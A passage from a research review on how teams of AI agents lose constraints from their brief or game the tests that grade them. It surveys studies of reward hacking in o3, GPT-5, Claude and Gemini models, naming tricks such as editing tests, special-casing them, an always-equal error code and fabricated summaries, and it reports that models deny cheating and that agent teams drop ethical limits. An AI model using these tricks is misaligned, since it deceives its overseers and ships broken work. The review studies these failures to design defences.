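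The date parser suggests two more difficulties. The advice to take care with ambiguous dates does not contradict the rule to reject them, so the check would let it into the working memory. SSGM also hides entries that have gone unused for too long. It gives each entry a relevance of

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the last use, η sets how fast relevance falls and κ sets the shape of the decline. With κ = 1 and η = 20 turns, an entry that nobody has used for 60 turns has a relevance of about 0.05. A coder that starts with written-out months might not need the rule on ambiguous dates for that long. Constraints from the brief should therefore be exempt from this rule, and every agent should see them in their original words.

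The figures on memory and drift in *Agent Drift* all come from simulation. Across 847 simulated workflows, task success was 87.3 per cent in stable teams and 50.6 per cent in drifting ones. Some passages refer to "our data" and to observations over 18 months, which could give the impression that someone had watched working teams for that long.

In the simulation, summarising the history every 50 turns reduced drift by 51.9 per cent. Sending work to more stable agents and resetting unstable ones reduced it by 63.0 per cent, and showing agents examples of their own early behaviour reduced it by 70.4 per cent. These results depend on how the simulation represents drift, so they are hypotheses to test with real agents. The measurements by Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that regular summaries help, because frequent summaries create more opportunities to lose constraints.

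The simulation measures drift with a stability index, a weighted average of 12 measures, including how similar an agent's outputs are over time, which tools it chooses and how often people have to correct it. Most of these compare an agent with its own first 20 interactions. A planner that misread the brief at the start could therefore look stable as long as it kept making the same mistake, and appear to drift once it corrected it. To detect drift from what the users wanted, a team has to compare its work with the brief.

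### When no agent holds the missing fact

A team of agents can remember every instruction and still break one that no single agent can follow alone. In *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a planner, an executor and a verifier share a limit of 20 commands. Each has good reasons for its commands, but none tracks the total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands.

Heng then showed the agents a live count of their commands. The median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit of 20. When the harness enforced the limit by refusing the twenty-first command, all five teams stopped at exactly 20. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the harness as the software that turns a model's outputs into actions and passes the results back. Giving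 the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 also prevented every violation. Neither measure reduced the average progress on the task.

When agents share a limit, giving the harness control of the count may work better than reminding them of the rule. But the harness has to count the quantity the task is graded on. In an earlier trial, Heng's harness counted a different quantity, and the number of teams that succeeded did not change. The later result comes from five runs per condition, on one task with one model. Heng, the paper's only author, works at the company Tote AI.

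Another of Heng's experiments tested what happens when no agent has the information a task requires. An agent read a log of 60 changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. With the whole log visible, the model solved all 40 tasks. When Heng hid the last change, the rest of the log was consistent with three versions, and the model solved 12 to 17 of 40, not significantly better than guessing. Longer reasoning, a second agent as verifier and a majority vote did not help. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

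According to Heng, an agent can always choose correctly if and only if, for each thing it might observe, some action is correct in every situation consistent with that observation. If k situations look the same and no action is correct in more than one of them, the best guessing strategy guarantees only a 1/k chance of success.

The coder in version B is in this position once the date rule has disappeared from every context and file. It could no longer tell whether the brief had required an error or month-first dates, and discussion with the tester and reviewer could not recover the answer. The coder might not even notice that something was missing. In a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 76 of 80 such tasks as if the hidden change had had no effect.

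### What an orchestrator compares with the brief

An orchestrator can supply the missing rule if it has the original brief and checks the team's work against it. How much it can notice depends on what it reads:

| Compared with the brief | What the orchestrator can notice | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The assignment, before work starts | A constraint that the assignment leaves out | Anything that goes wrong later |
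| The worker's summary | A change of plan that the worker mentions | A change that the worker leaves out |
| The test score | Work that fails the tests | Special-cased code, or tests that enforce the wrong rule |
| The code and the changes to the tests | The cause of the failure in either version of the date parser | Faults that show only when the program runs |

The orchestrator can check assignments quickly because they are short and it often writes them itself. It could require each assignment to quote the relevant constraints word for word. Reading the code takes much longer, so the orchestrator might do it only at certain points, such as when a worker changes a test or reports that a part is complete.

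When the orchestrator finds that work has departed from the brief, it can send the work back with the brief's exact wording and a list of what no longer fits. If the worker keeps returning to the wrong goal, the orchestrator can assign the task to a fresh agent. If the brief itself is unclear, it should stop and ask the people who wrote it. It should not intervene at every opportunity, because the untrained steering agent described earlier made its team worse and did the most harm when it had to step in at every handover.

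It is hard to tell how much oversight helps, because an added agent often brings added information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, stress that a comparison between team designs can confuse the two. For example, Heng analysed published results from TeamBench, a set of tasks for teams with separate roles, and found that the full team's pass rate was 13.4 percentage points higher than that of a single agent without the specification. When a missing sign-off no longer counted as failure, the team's pass rate was 36.0 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for a single agent with the specification, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the specification to an agent that needs it.

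### Planners, workers and judges at Cursor

Cursor has published one of the few accounts of oversight in very large teams. Its planners, workers and judge agent worked on a web browser. Fortune (2026) reported that hundreds of agents took part, and Lin used both planners and sub-planners to create the tasks.

ZenML, a software vendor that summarised Cursor's account, adds that keeping workers to their own tasks removed the delays of an earlier design in which all agents had equal roles. Each cycle ended with the judge's decision, and the next cycle started fresh. ZenML credits these fresh starts with reducing drift and tunnel vision.

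The restart makes sense, given how readily agents imitate the record in front of them. But the summary doesn't compare teams with and without it, so it is unclear how much drift it prevented. Because the work is divided so sharply, workers never consider the wider project, and they will follow a project-wide constraint only if the planner includes it in their task. The judge may notice the omission at the end of the cycle, but by then other workers may have built on the result.

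### Better business results, worse conduct

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to ethical limits that conflict with a business goal when a team of AI agents divides up the task. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. In ten of the 12 tasks, a team of consultants wrote a proposal for a client whose request resembled a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. One client was a bank that wanted to earn more from lending to poorer households. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal.

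The other two tasks were programming projects. A project manager divided the work among coders, who approved one another's code. In one project, the team built a news recommender that had to attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation low. In the other, the team built a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, balancing cost against missed cases. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each programming task 50 times, and compared the teams with a single agent using the same model.

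With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting tasks, model judges scored ethics from 1 to 7 against the published principles Anthropic uses to train Claude, and single agents averaged 2.92 points higher. Some of this difference was because single agents refused more often, and refusals earned high ethics scores. Among proposals that addressed the request, the difference was still 2.27 points.

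People who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated the teams' work as less ethical. Across 74 proposals, teams averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while single agents averaged 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, so Shen, Zhu and colleagues could not measure how often raters agreed.

Agents with broad roles often raised concerns within the teams, but agents with narrow tasks ignored the messages and later stopped including the senders in their emails. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore heard mainly from agents that had gone along with the request. Among the programmers, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code.

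In one team's news recommender, a constraint weakened between the brief and the code. The brief allowed at most 5 per cent misinformation among the top 50 articles, but the team's documentation set a target of less than 20 per cent. Another agent then wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be misinformation, and 88 per cent of the top 50 were. That agent may have thought it was listing articles for moderators to check, since its comments describe a high misinformation score as a high "priority". A single agent's recommender also broke the limit, with 20 per cent misinformation. It attracted 2.7 million views, compared with 4.1 million for the team's, so an orchestrator that looked only at views would have preferred the team's version.

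The consulting results are weaker evidence of drift, because the clients' requests invited harmful proposals and the ethical limits came from the model's training rather than the brief. A team that proposed ways to keep poor borrowers in debt for longer was arguably following its brief closely. The team lost an ethical limit that the single agent applied without being told to.

The gap also depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap (on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. One scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other had trouble sending emails in the right format.

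Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared 90 consulting teams with different structures and found that those with a manager, either in a hierarchy or at a central hub, did slightly worse on both business goals and ethics. They also say that simple review-based remedies failed to close the gap, but give no figures. None of the managers was specifically assigned to check the work against a fixed list of constraints, so the study did not test whether that would help.

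### An orchestrator that reads only summaries and scores

The orchestrator of the date parser receives a report that the library handles all required formats and passes 50 of 50 tests. It would receive the same report from version A, version B and a team whose library worked. By Heng's condition, the orchestrator cannot determine from that report whether to accept the library. A more capable orchestrator, or a team of orchestrators that all read the same report, would have the same problem.

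The orchestrator's memory can also drift. It usually works for longer than any of the workers, so it may go through more compactions. If the rule in its copy of the brief has changed to reading ambiguous dates month first, it will approve version B even after reading the code, and it will send back work that follows the original rule. It will also make the drift worse by repeating the wrong rule in every new assignment. Similarly, an orchestrator that chooses between workers by their scores can end up favouring the ones that game the tests.

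To avoid this, the orchestrator needs the original brief in its context and direct access to the work. It doesn't have to read everything. Suppose a lost constraint affects ten pieces of work, and the orchestrator has a one-in-five chance of reading each piece and recognises the problem in 80 per cent of the affected pieces it reads. Its chance of finding the problem in any one piece is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its chance of finding it at least once is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83 per cent. If it read only summaries, it would miss the problem even after reading all ten if each left the constraint out.

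This calculation assumes that each reading gives the orchestrator an independent chance to notice the problem. If the orchestrator has lost the constraint, it will miss the problem every time, however much of the work it reads. The harness should therefore supply the brief again at each check, along with the actual changes to the code and tests. For the date parser, the harness could also run 03/04/2025 through the library and show the orchestrator the result beside the rule.

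## Working out which failure a team has

Both versions of the date parser pass all 50 visible tests and fail 18 of the 40 later ones, so the totals alone don't show whether the coder gamed the tests or the team lost the rule on ambiguous dates.

The logs may show which failure a team has, but they are long and split between agents. In version B, the planner's log contains the original rule and the coder's log contains an instruction to read dates month first. Each log looks reasonable by itself, and the loss shows only when someone compares the handover notes in order. In a survey of agent teams, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that an invented fact or a misdirected message can spread through several rounds of interaction and make it hard to tell where the trouble began.

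Logs also contain distractions. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that had to find a figure in a university paper. An early web search used a poor description and returned the wrong results, which misled every later step. A model that read the roughly 16,000-token log blamed a different step, in which an agent had tried to open a file. That step contained the words "Error" and "file not found", while the bad search looked harmless.

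### The pattern of failed tests

The failed tests are the easiest evidence to get, and sorting them by the rule each one checks would show the difference between versions A and B. Suppose 18 of the 40 later tests contain ambiguous dates. In version B, the library fails those 18 and passes the other 22. In version A, if the crude parser does equally badly on everything, about 8 of its 18 failures are on ambiguous dates and about 10 are on other tests.

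A cluster is weak evidence when there are only a few failures. If a library failed three of the 40 tests at random, all three would contain ambiguous dates about 8 per cent of the time.

Even a clear pattern of failures can mislead. The crude parser in version A might read every numerical date month first because that is easiest to program. It would then fail every test on ambiguous dates, and the gamed library would show much the same cluster as the drifted one. Drift could also scatter failures across every input format if the team had lost a rule about the standard form of the output. A coder that cannot handle two-digit years also produces a cluster, without gaming or drifting.

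Changing the visible tests slightly gives a second piece of evidence. A script could alter the day or year in each test and compute the new expected answer using the rule the visible tests follow, even if that rule is wrong. The library in version B should pass nearly all of these variants, because its parser applies the month-first rule everywhere. The library in version A should fail many of them, because the new strings no longer match the stored ones. A real but fragile parser might also fail some, so someone still has to read the code.

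Asking the coder to state the rule on ambiguous dates also helps. In version A it should give the right rule, and in version B it should answer that the library reads such dates month first.

### Fourteen failure modes and no place for gaming

The best-known list of ways agent teams fail is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). With six expert annotators, they studied seven systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 failure modes. Some concern the specification, such as disobeying the task instructions or losing the conversation history. Others concern agents working at cross purposes, such as withholding information or drifting off the task. The last three concern checking: stopping too early, verifying too little and verifying incorrectly.

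None of the 14 labels is for gaming. Someone labelling version A would probably mark the coder as disobeying the task specification and the reviewer as verifying incorrectly, but both labels also fit version B. The labeller might add task derailment or withheld information for B, but only after noticing how the rule changed between handovers. Someone given only the two shared labels would have no basis for choosing a repair.

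*Incorrect verification* is a particularly broad label. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 44 of 95 failed runs. The original errors in those 44 runs included 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handovers, 4 misread observations and 2 defective briefs. A verifier would have needed to check something different for each kind of error. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a 2026 study of investigation agents, reports incorrect verification in 50 per cent of one model's successful runs, as well as 94 per cent of its failed ones.

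*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a newer taxonomy, comes closer to version B. It covers agents that each keep a private context, and it lists "scope distortion" among the failures of delegation. It treats this as a sharper form of disobeying the task specification, because the agent that receives a distorted assignment can't see the original.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues also tried two repairs on ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an added step that checked the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. These repairs don't correspond exactly to re-anchoring and hardening, so the larger gain from the check doesn't show that hardening works better. A check against the overall goal can catch a drifted program as well as a gamed one, and a role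 description tells an agent how to do its job without necessarily repeating the brief. The researchers also didn't sort ChatDev's failures into gaming and drift, so the trials did not test whether matching the repair to the failure helps.

### Finding the agent and the step

Other researchers try to find where a run went wrong. Their standard benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake. A hand-designed team produced 58 of the runs, and teams that a program assembled for each task produced the other 126. The hand-designed team's runs are longer, with a median of about 33 steps.

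Early results were poor. Ge and colleagues report that one method found the marked step in 7.02 per cent of the hand-designed team's runs, while random guessing would have found it in 4.16 per cent. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model turns the log into a graph of which agent reused whose work, then follows the links backwards and checks each one against the log. By August 2026, this method had found the step in 55.2 per cent of the automatically assembled teams' runs and the agent in 71.2 per cent. On the hand-designed team's runs, it found the step in 29.3 per cent and the agent in 63.8 per cent. An earlier method identified the agent more often in those runs, at 72.4 per cent.

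Much of the progress came from better models. Claude Opus 5 found the step in 46.4 per cent of the automatically assembled teams' runs just by reading the raw log. Layout mattered more for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy rose from 20.6 to 48.4 per cent when Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing their content. Storing a team's logs in that form could be a first step towards making its failures traceable.

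Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. Wang, Wen and colleagues noticed that a content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 hand-designed runs. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels attribute 4 of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents, so a method that correctly identified the crash would lose marks on those 21.

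*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single marked step may also be too strict a standard. Three experts independently reviewed every step of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed only 16.2 per cent, and just one expert blamed 56.1 per cent. The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of how the team should have proceeded. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another accepts a team that starts by writing code.

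They then scored models on how well they ranked the steps by the number of experts who blamed them, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-designed team and 0.79 on the automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Mixing models from different companies improved the results further. Kim and colleagues conclude that the earlier, near-random results came largely from the design of the benchmarks, not the models' lack of ability.

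That seems partly right. They changed the models and the scoring at the same time, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Opus 5 scored 46.4 per cent on the old single labels, which suggests that newer models would have improved the results even without the new scoring.

A larger problem for choosing between hardening and re-anchoring is that Who&When includes only failed runs. It would have counted a team that successfully gamed its score as a success and left it out. Accuracy on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence of how well anyone can recognise gaming. Finding the step where a run went wrong also isn't enough to identify the failure. Someone could know that the date parser went wrong when the coder wrote a certain function and still not know why the coder wrote it that way.

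### Which controls reach which errors

Wang, Wen and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, bears more directly on the choice of repair. For each run, an instance of Claude read the whole log and recorded where the error entered, what evidence contradicted it and which controls could have caught it. Several controls could count for the same run, but only one as the most direct.

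| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge | 70 | 11 |
| A task contract fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |

An independent judge is a form of hardening, and a fixed task contract is close to the protected copy of the brief used in re-anchoring. These two controls would have reached 70 and 64 of the 95 runs, so at least 39 runs would have been reached by both. This counts against the idea that each failure responds to only one kind of repair. But a control that reaches an error may not fix it. The annotator judged the controls from the logs, and nobody reran the agents with any of the controls in place. The paper also reports no human check of the annotations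 beyond a comparison with the steps marked in Who&When, where the two agreed to within one step in 59 per cent of runs.

The study recorded drift, defined as divergence from an explicit goal, plan or policy, in 36 runs. This definition is broader than goal drift, because a team can abandon a plan and still serve the brief. Again, there is no category for gaming. The closest is fabrication, with 25 runs in which the first error was an agent stating a fact or claiming a check without any basis. In one run, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. That would be gaming if the verifier did it to win approval, but the categories don't cover motive.

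In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. So an orchestrator or a person diagnosing a failure has a fair chance of finding a contradiction by searching the log.

Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the error. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Restoring the agents to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it.

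There is some evidence that a diagnosis leads to better repairs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, built FlowFixer, which repairs workflows that people assemble from ready-made steps. It classifies the cause of a failure and picks a matching kind of repair, such as format checks for a badly formatted reply or a new structure for a poorly divided task. FlowFixer repaired 71.3 per cent of failed workflows, outperforming other methods by 11.9 to 27.6 per cent. It also screens proposed repairs before running them and learns from past attempts, so matching accounts for only part of the advantage. Its list of causes includes poor division of tasks and conflicting context, which could both contribute to drift, but this list also leaves out gaming.

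### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the task

Sometimes several explanations fit the same log. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. The new name could look like an attempt to fool a check for a conversation with Alex. It could equally be confusion, since the agent gained nothing from the long wait.

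An experiment can help identify the right explanation when a log fits more than one. DoVer, a debugging method for agent teams, tests a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and rerunning the task to see whether the outcome improves. Two such reruns would help diagnose the date parser failure. Giving the coder the original rule on ambiguous dates should correct only version B. Removing the coder's access to the visible tests should change only version A.

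Agents don't behave the same way every time, so one successful rerun proves little. Ge and colleagues reran the task with the bad web search four more times without changing anything, and two runs succeeded. If half of all unchanged reruns succeed, a change that does nothing will still be followed by one success half the time, and by three in a row one time in eight. A fair test therefore includes some reruns without the change.

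Ge and colleagues use this variation to diagnose failures. They rerun a failed task several times and look for actions that recur in the failed runs but not in the successful ones. This method found the marked step in 29.35 per cent of all Who&When runs. It is weaker for gaming and drift, because a team that makes the same mistake every time provides no successful runs for comparison. Deliberately changing one step avoids this problem, provided someone has a good idea of which step to change.

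### Choosing a repair under doubt

Often the evidence will leave some doubt. A simple rule can still help, and the numbers here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose hardening cures gaming 80 per cent of the time and drift 10 per cent, while re-anchoring cures gaming 30 per cent of the time and drift 70 per cent. If the probability of gaming is q, and drift is the only alternative, the chances of a cure are:

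- hardening: 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q
- re-anchoring: 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q

Hardening is the better first choice only when the probability of gaming, q, is above 0.6/1.1, or about 55 per cent. At even odds, re-anchoring is slightly better, with a 50 per cent chance of a cure compared with 45 per cent for hardening.

The threshold depends on all four cure rates. Re-anchoring does well here partly because it sometimes cures gaming, an effect researchers have measured for restated goals. If it never cured gaming, the threshold would fall to about 43 per cent.

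Near the threshold, running a diagnostic test first can help more than choosing either repair blindly. If the two failures are equally likely, a perfect test would always identify the right repair and raise the chance of a cure from 50 to 75 per cent. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever failure the team has, would raise it to 64 per cent. Running the library on altered copies of its visible tests might be that accurate and needs very few resources.

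The same test is useless if the team is already 90 per cent sure that the problem is gaming. Even if the test pointed to drift, gaming would still be about 69 per cent likely, which is above the threshold, so the team should harden its checks whatever the result. A test is worth running only if some result would change the team's choice and the benefit of that change justifies the resources the test uses.

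A team could also apply both repairs at once. If the repairs worked independently, the invented rates would give an 86 per cent chance of curing gaming and a 73 per cent chance of curing drift. If the two failures are equally likely, that averages about 80 per cent, slightly better than a perfect diagnosis followed by one repair. When both repairs take little work and do no harm, the team can skip the diagnosis. But hardening a metric requires new tests, and each one can reject correct work. Re-anchoring means checking everything the team has already built against the brief, and an untrained steering agent made its team worse. Diagnosing first is most useful when the two failures are about equally likely and the repairs take a lot of work, or when the wrong repair could do damage.

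## Restating the goal to a team that is gaming its metric

Adding instructions to the prompt of an agent that has an opportunity to cheat often reduces gaming, but by very different amounts. Researchers have mainly used this kind of experiment to test whether re-anchoring is the wrong repair for gaming, as it would be if the reasoning about version A of the date parser held in general. The coder there had the rule on ambiguous dates the whole time, so showing it the brief again should change nothing.

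### Models that knew what users wanted

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes cheating by OpenAI's model o3. METR found gaming in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on another, larger set. METR suggests that o3 may have gamed RE-Bench more because it could read the whole scoring function there.

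In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program but planned to return the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. METR asked it ten times whether this was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably claimed that its shortcuts were what users wanted.

METR then tried adding instructions to a task that o3 had gamed in every earlier run. The task was to speed up a script that trains a model without much changing the model it produces. In 80 per cent of 20 runs with the original prompt, o3's first response included a plan to cheat. When METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended, the figure was 95 per cent. "Please do not cheat" left it at 80 per cent, and "Please do not reward hack" brought it to 70 per cent. The figure was also 70 per cent when METR told o3 that researchers working on Alzheimer's disease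 would use the script.

A modest effect is still possible, since 14 cheats in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 48 to 85 per cent. But twenty runs per prompt are enough to rule out an effect close in size to that of the stronger system prompt in the stock-trading test, which nearly eliminated goal drift.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an informal one-week project, found that o3 gamed the same task in 10 of 10 runs. Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model made no difference, nor did rewriting the whole prompt more clearly. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced gaming to 3 of 10 runs. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large, although several prompts were tried and the model judge was checked on only a few examples. The warning only added a penalty for cheating and gave o3 no new information about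 the goal.

Later models don't always admit they did something wrong. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, a 2026 news report, all five models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. When asked afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. But *Truthgate* (2026), a study of three Claude 5.5 models on impossible programming tasks, found that they disclosed every cheat when asked and almost none unasked. A team could therefore ask its agents whether they took shortcuts, but it shouldn't treat "no" as proof that they didn't.

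### Tests that contradict the brief

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tried both kinds of repair on the same tasks. The researchers altered the tests for 103 hard programming puzzles and 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects so that no correct program could pass. In one version of each task, they changed the expected answer in a single test, and in the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions gave the written specification priority over the tests, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. The eight models could read and edit the tests, and in the standard setup they could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests.

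On the puzzles with self-contradictory tests, the researchers compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests. The strictest told it to look for tests that conflicted with the specification and, if it found any, to stop and explain the problem rather than shape the code to pass them. The most effective prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 per cent. With the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time, down from more than 85 per cent with the two loosest. Scores on the original, solvable puzzles did not differ significantly between the prompts.

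Some of that 92 per cent may not strictly be gaming. An agent told both to follow the specification and to pass all tests has conflicting orders, and it obeys one of them by passing the tests. But this can't be the whole explanation, because both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under another prompt that left out the demand to pass all tests. They seem to have needed an instruction about what to do with a wrong test.

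Strict wording helped much less on the bug-fixing tasks. When the tests were self-contradictory, GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of these tasks under the strict prompt and 66 per cent under a looser one. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 and 55 per cent, respectively. When only one expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the bug-fixing tasks, compared with 2.9 per cent of the puzzles.

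Among the bug-fixing tasks, the models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain this gap. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the models cheated less on hard tasks because even a shortcut requires an agent to understand the code. Giving the agents more tools raised cheating on these tasks, along with honest performance. More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

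Some agents obeyed the rule against changing tests but cheated in other ways. GPT-5 made an error code that counted as equal to any text a test compared it with. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its calls from a test and gave a different answer the second time. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, but the OpenAI models used a wider range of methods. Forbidding one method leaves the others open, and a prompt that tries to list them all needs the same constant patching as a weak check.

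### Hidden tests and an exit

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to near zero, because an agent can't fit its code to a wrong answer it has never seen. But it also lowered scores on the original tasks, probably because honest agents use visible tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them. It did not stop agents from special-casing the tests or changing how comparisons worked.

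Zhong and colleagues also gave agents an exit. An agent that found an error in the task could submit a set phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. Without this, the strict prompt told the agent to stop, but the software kept returning failed tests and asking for another attempt. For GPT-5, on bug-fixing tasks with self-contradictory tests, the results were:

| Setup | Cheating by GPT-5 |
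|---|---|
| Looser wording, visible tests | 66% |
| Strict wording, visible tests | 54% |
| Strict wording, visible tests and an exit | 9% |
| Hidden tests | Near zero |

The exit also reduced o3's cheating from 49 to 12 per cent, but it had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Scores on the original tasks fell slightly. Averaged across models, allowing several submissions raised cheating from 33 to 38 per cent and honest success from 80 to 83 per cent.

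For GPT-5, this supports the claim that hardening reduces gaming more than restating the goal does. The exit, which gives the agent something acceptable to do when the test and the goal conflict, did nearly as well. It leaves both the test and the goal unchanged, so it is neither hardening nor re-anchoring.

### A written policy and a way to report faults

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, measured the effects of written rules and exits separately. The study used nine puzzles from EvilGenie, the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues. The puzzles' tests were already faulty, mostly because they rejected valid answers. Eight models attempted each puzzle five times under each of five conditions, for 360 runs per condition.

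One condition added a short instruction that defined reward hacking and told the agent not to complete the task if doing so would require it. Gomez calls this a single sentence, though the prompt contains four. The written policy was a longer document that listed seven kinds of forbidden behaviour, with examples such as returning stored answers. The reporting channel was a tool for sending a structured report to a human reviewer. The share of runs with gaming was:

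| Added to the task | All eight models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Other six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 55.6% | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Short instruction | 16.9% | 42.2% | 48.9% | 7.4% |
| Reporting channel | 15.0% | 37.8% | 28.9% | 8.9% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 2.6% |
| Policy and channel | 5.3% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 0% |

The policy and channel together eliminated gaming in six models, and all the remaining gaming came from the two Gemini models. The agents solved about as many puzzles as before (52.5 per cent, up from 50.6 per cent), although the study could have missed a change of a few points either way.

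The short instruction seems to have increased gaming by Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 11 of 45 runs to 22, but with eight models compared, one rise of this size could be chance. The model also took 40 per cent more steps and solved more puzzles. Gomez counts any edit to the test files as gaming, even if the submitted program is correct, so in some of these runs the model may have written a correct program and repaired a test. In the four conditions without the short instruction, 70 of the 193 gamed runs combined an edited test with a correct program.

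Agents often noticed the faults without reporting them. A model that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments found concerns about the tests in 797 of 1,800 runs, but only 213 submitted answers mentioned any. When agents had the reporting tool, they sent 154 reports, 153 of which identified the actual fault. Someone could use such reports to correct the tests, so giving agents this exit can also improve the tests.

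We can infer little about false alarms from that accuracy, because every puzzle that came with the tool had a real fault. If agents use an exit too readily, the team could lose good work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks are broken and an exit reduces gaming on those from 54 to 9 per cent, as it did for GPT-5. The exit then prevents nine gamed results. But if agents also wrongly give up on 1 per cent of the 980 sound tasks, the team loses about ten pieces of good work.

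The main limitation is that the study used only nine puzzles. Without any added measure, the gaming rate ranged from 2.5 per cent on one puzzle to 77.5 per cent on another, so Gomez estimates that 360 runs provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. Her most cautious analysis still shows a clear effect, with the odds of gaming falling by a factor of between 2 and 15.

Gomez included only models that gamed at least 8 per cent of runs in a first screening, which excluded six others, so 23.6 per cent is not a typical rate. The effect of the reporting channel is also hard to separate from the effect of the prompt's wording. The prompt described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests", and only the combined condition stated that reporting a problem didn't count as failing the task.

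### Naming the exploit in advance

Agents can game a metric even when no faulty test is involved. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. In one, a sales agent that had missed its quota could reach it by recording an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, an agent had to summarise articles, but one of the files was empty and the scoring program checked only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and invented a summary of the missing article.

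Every leading model in the tests gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Forbidding the exact exploit each setting allowed reduced gaming in every model except Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed to begin with. The ban nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but made little difference in the programming settings.

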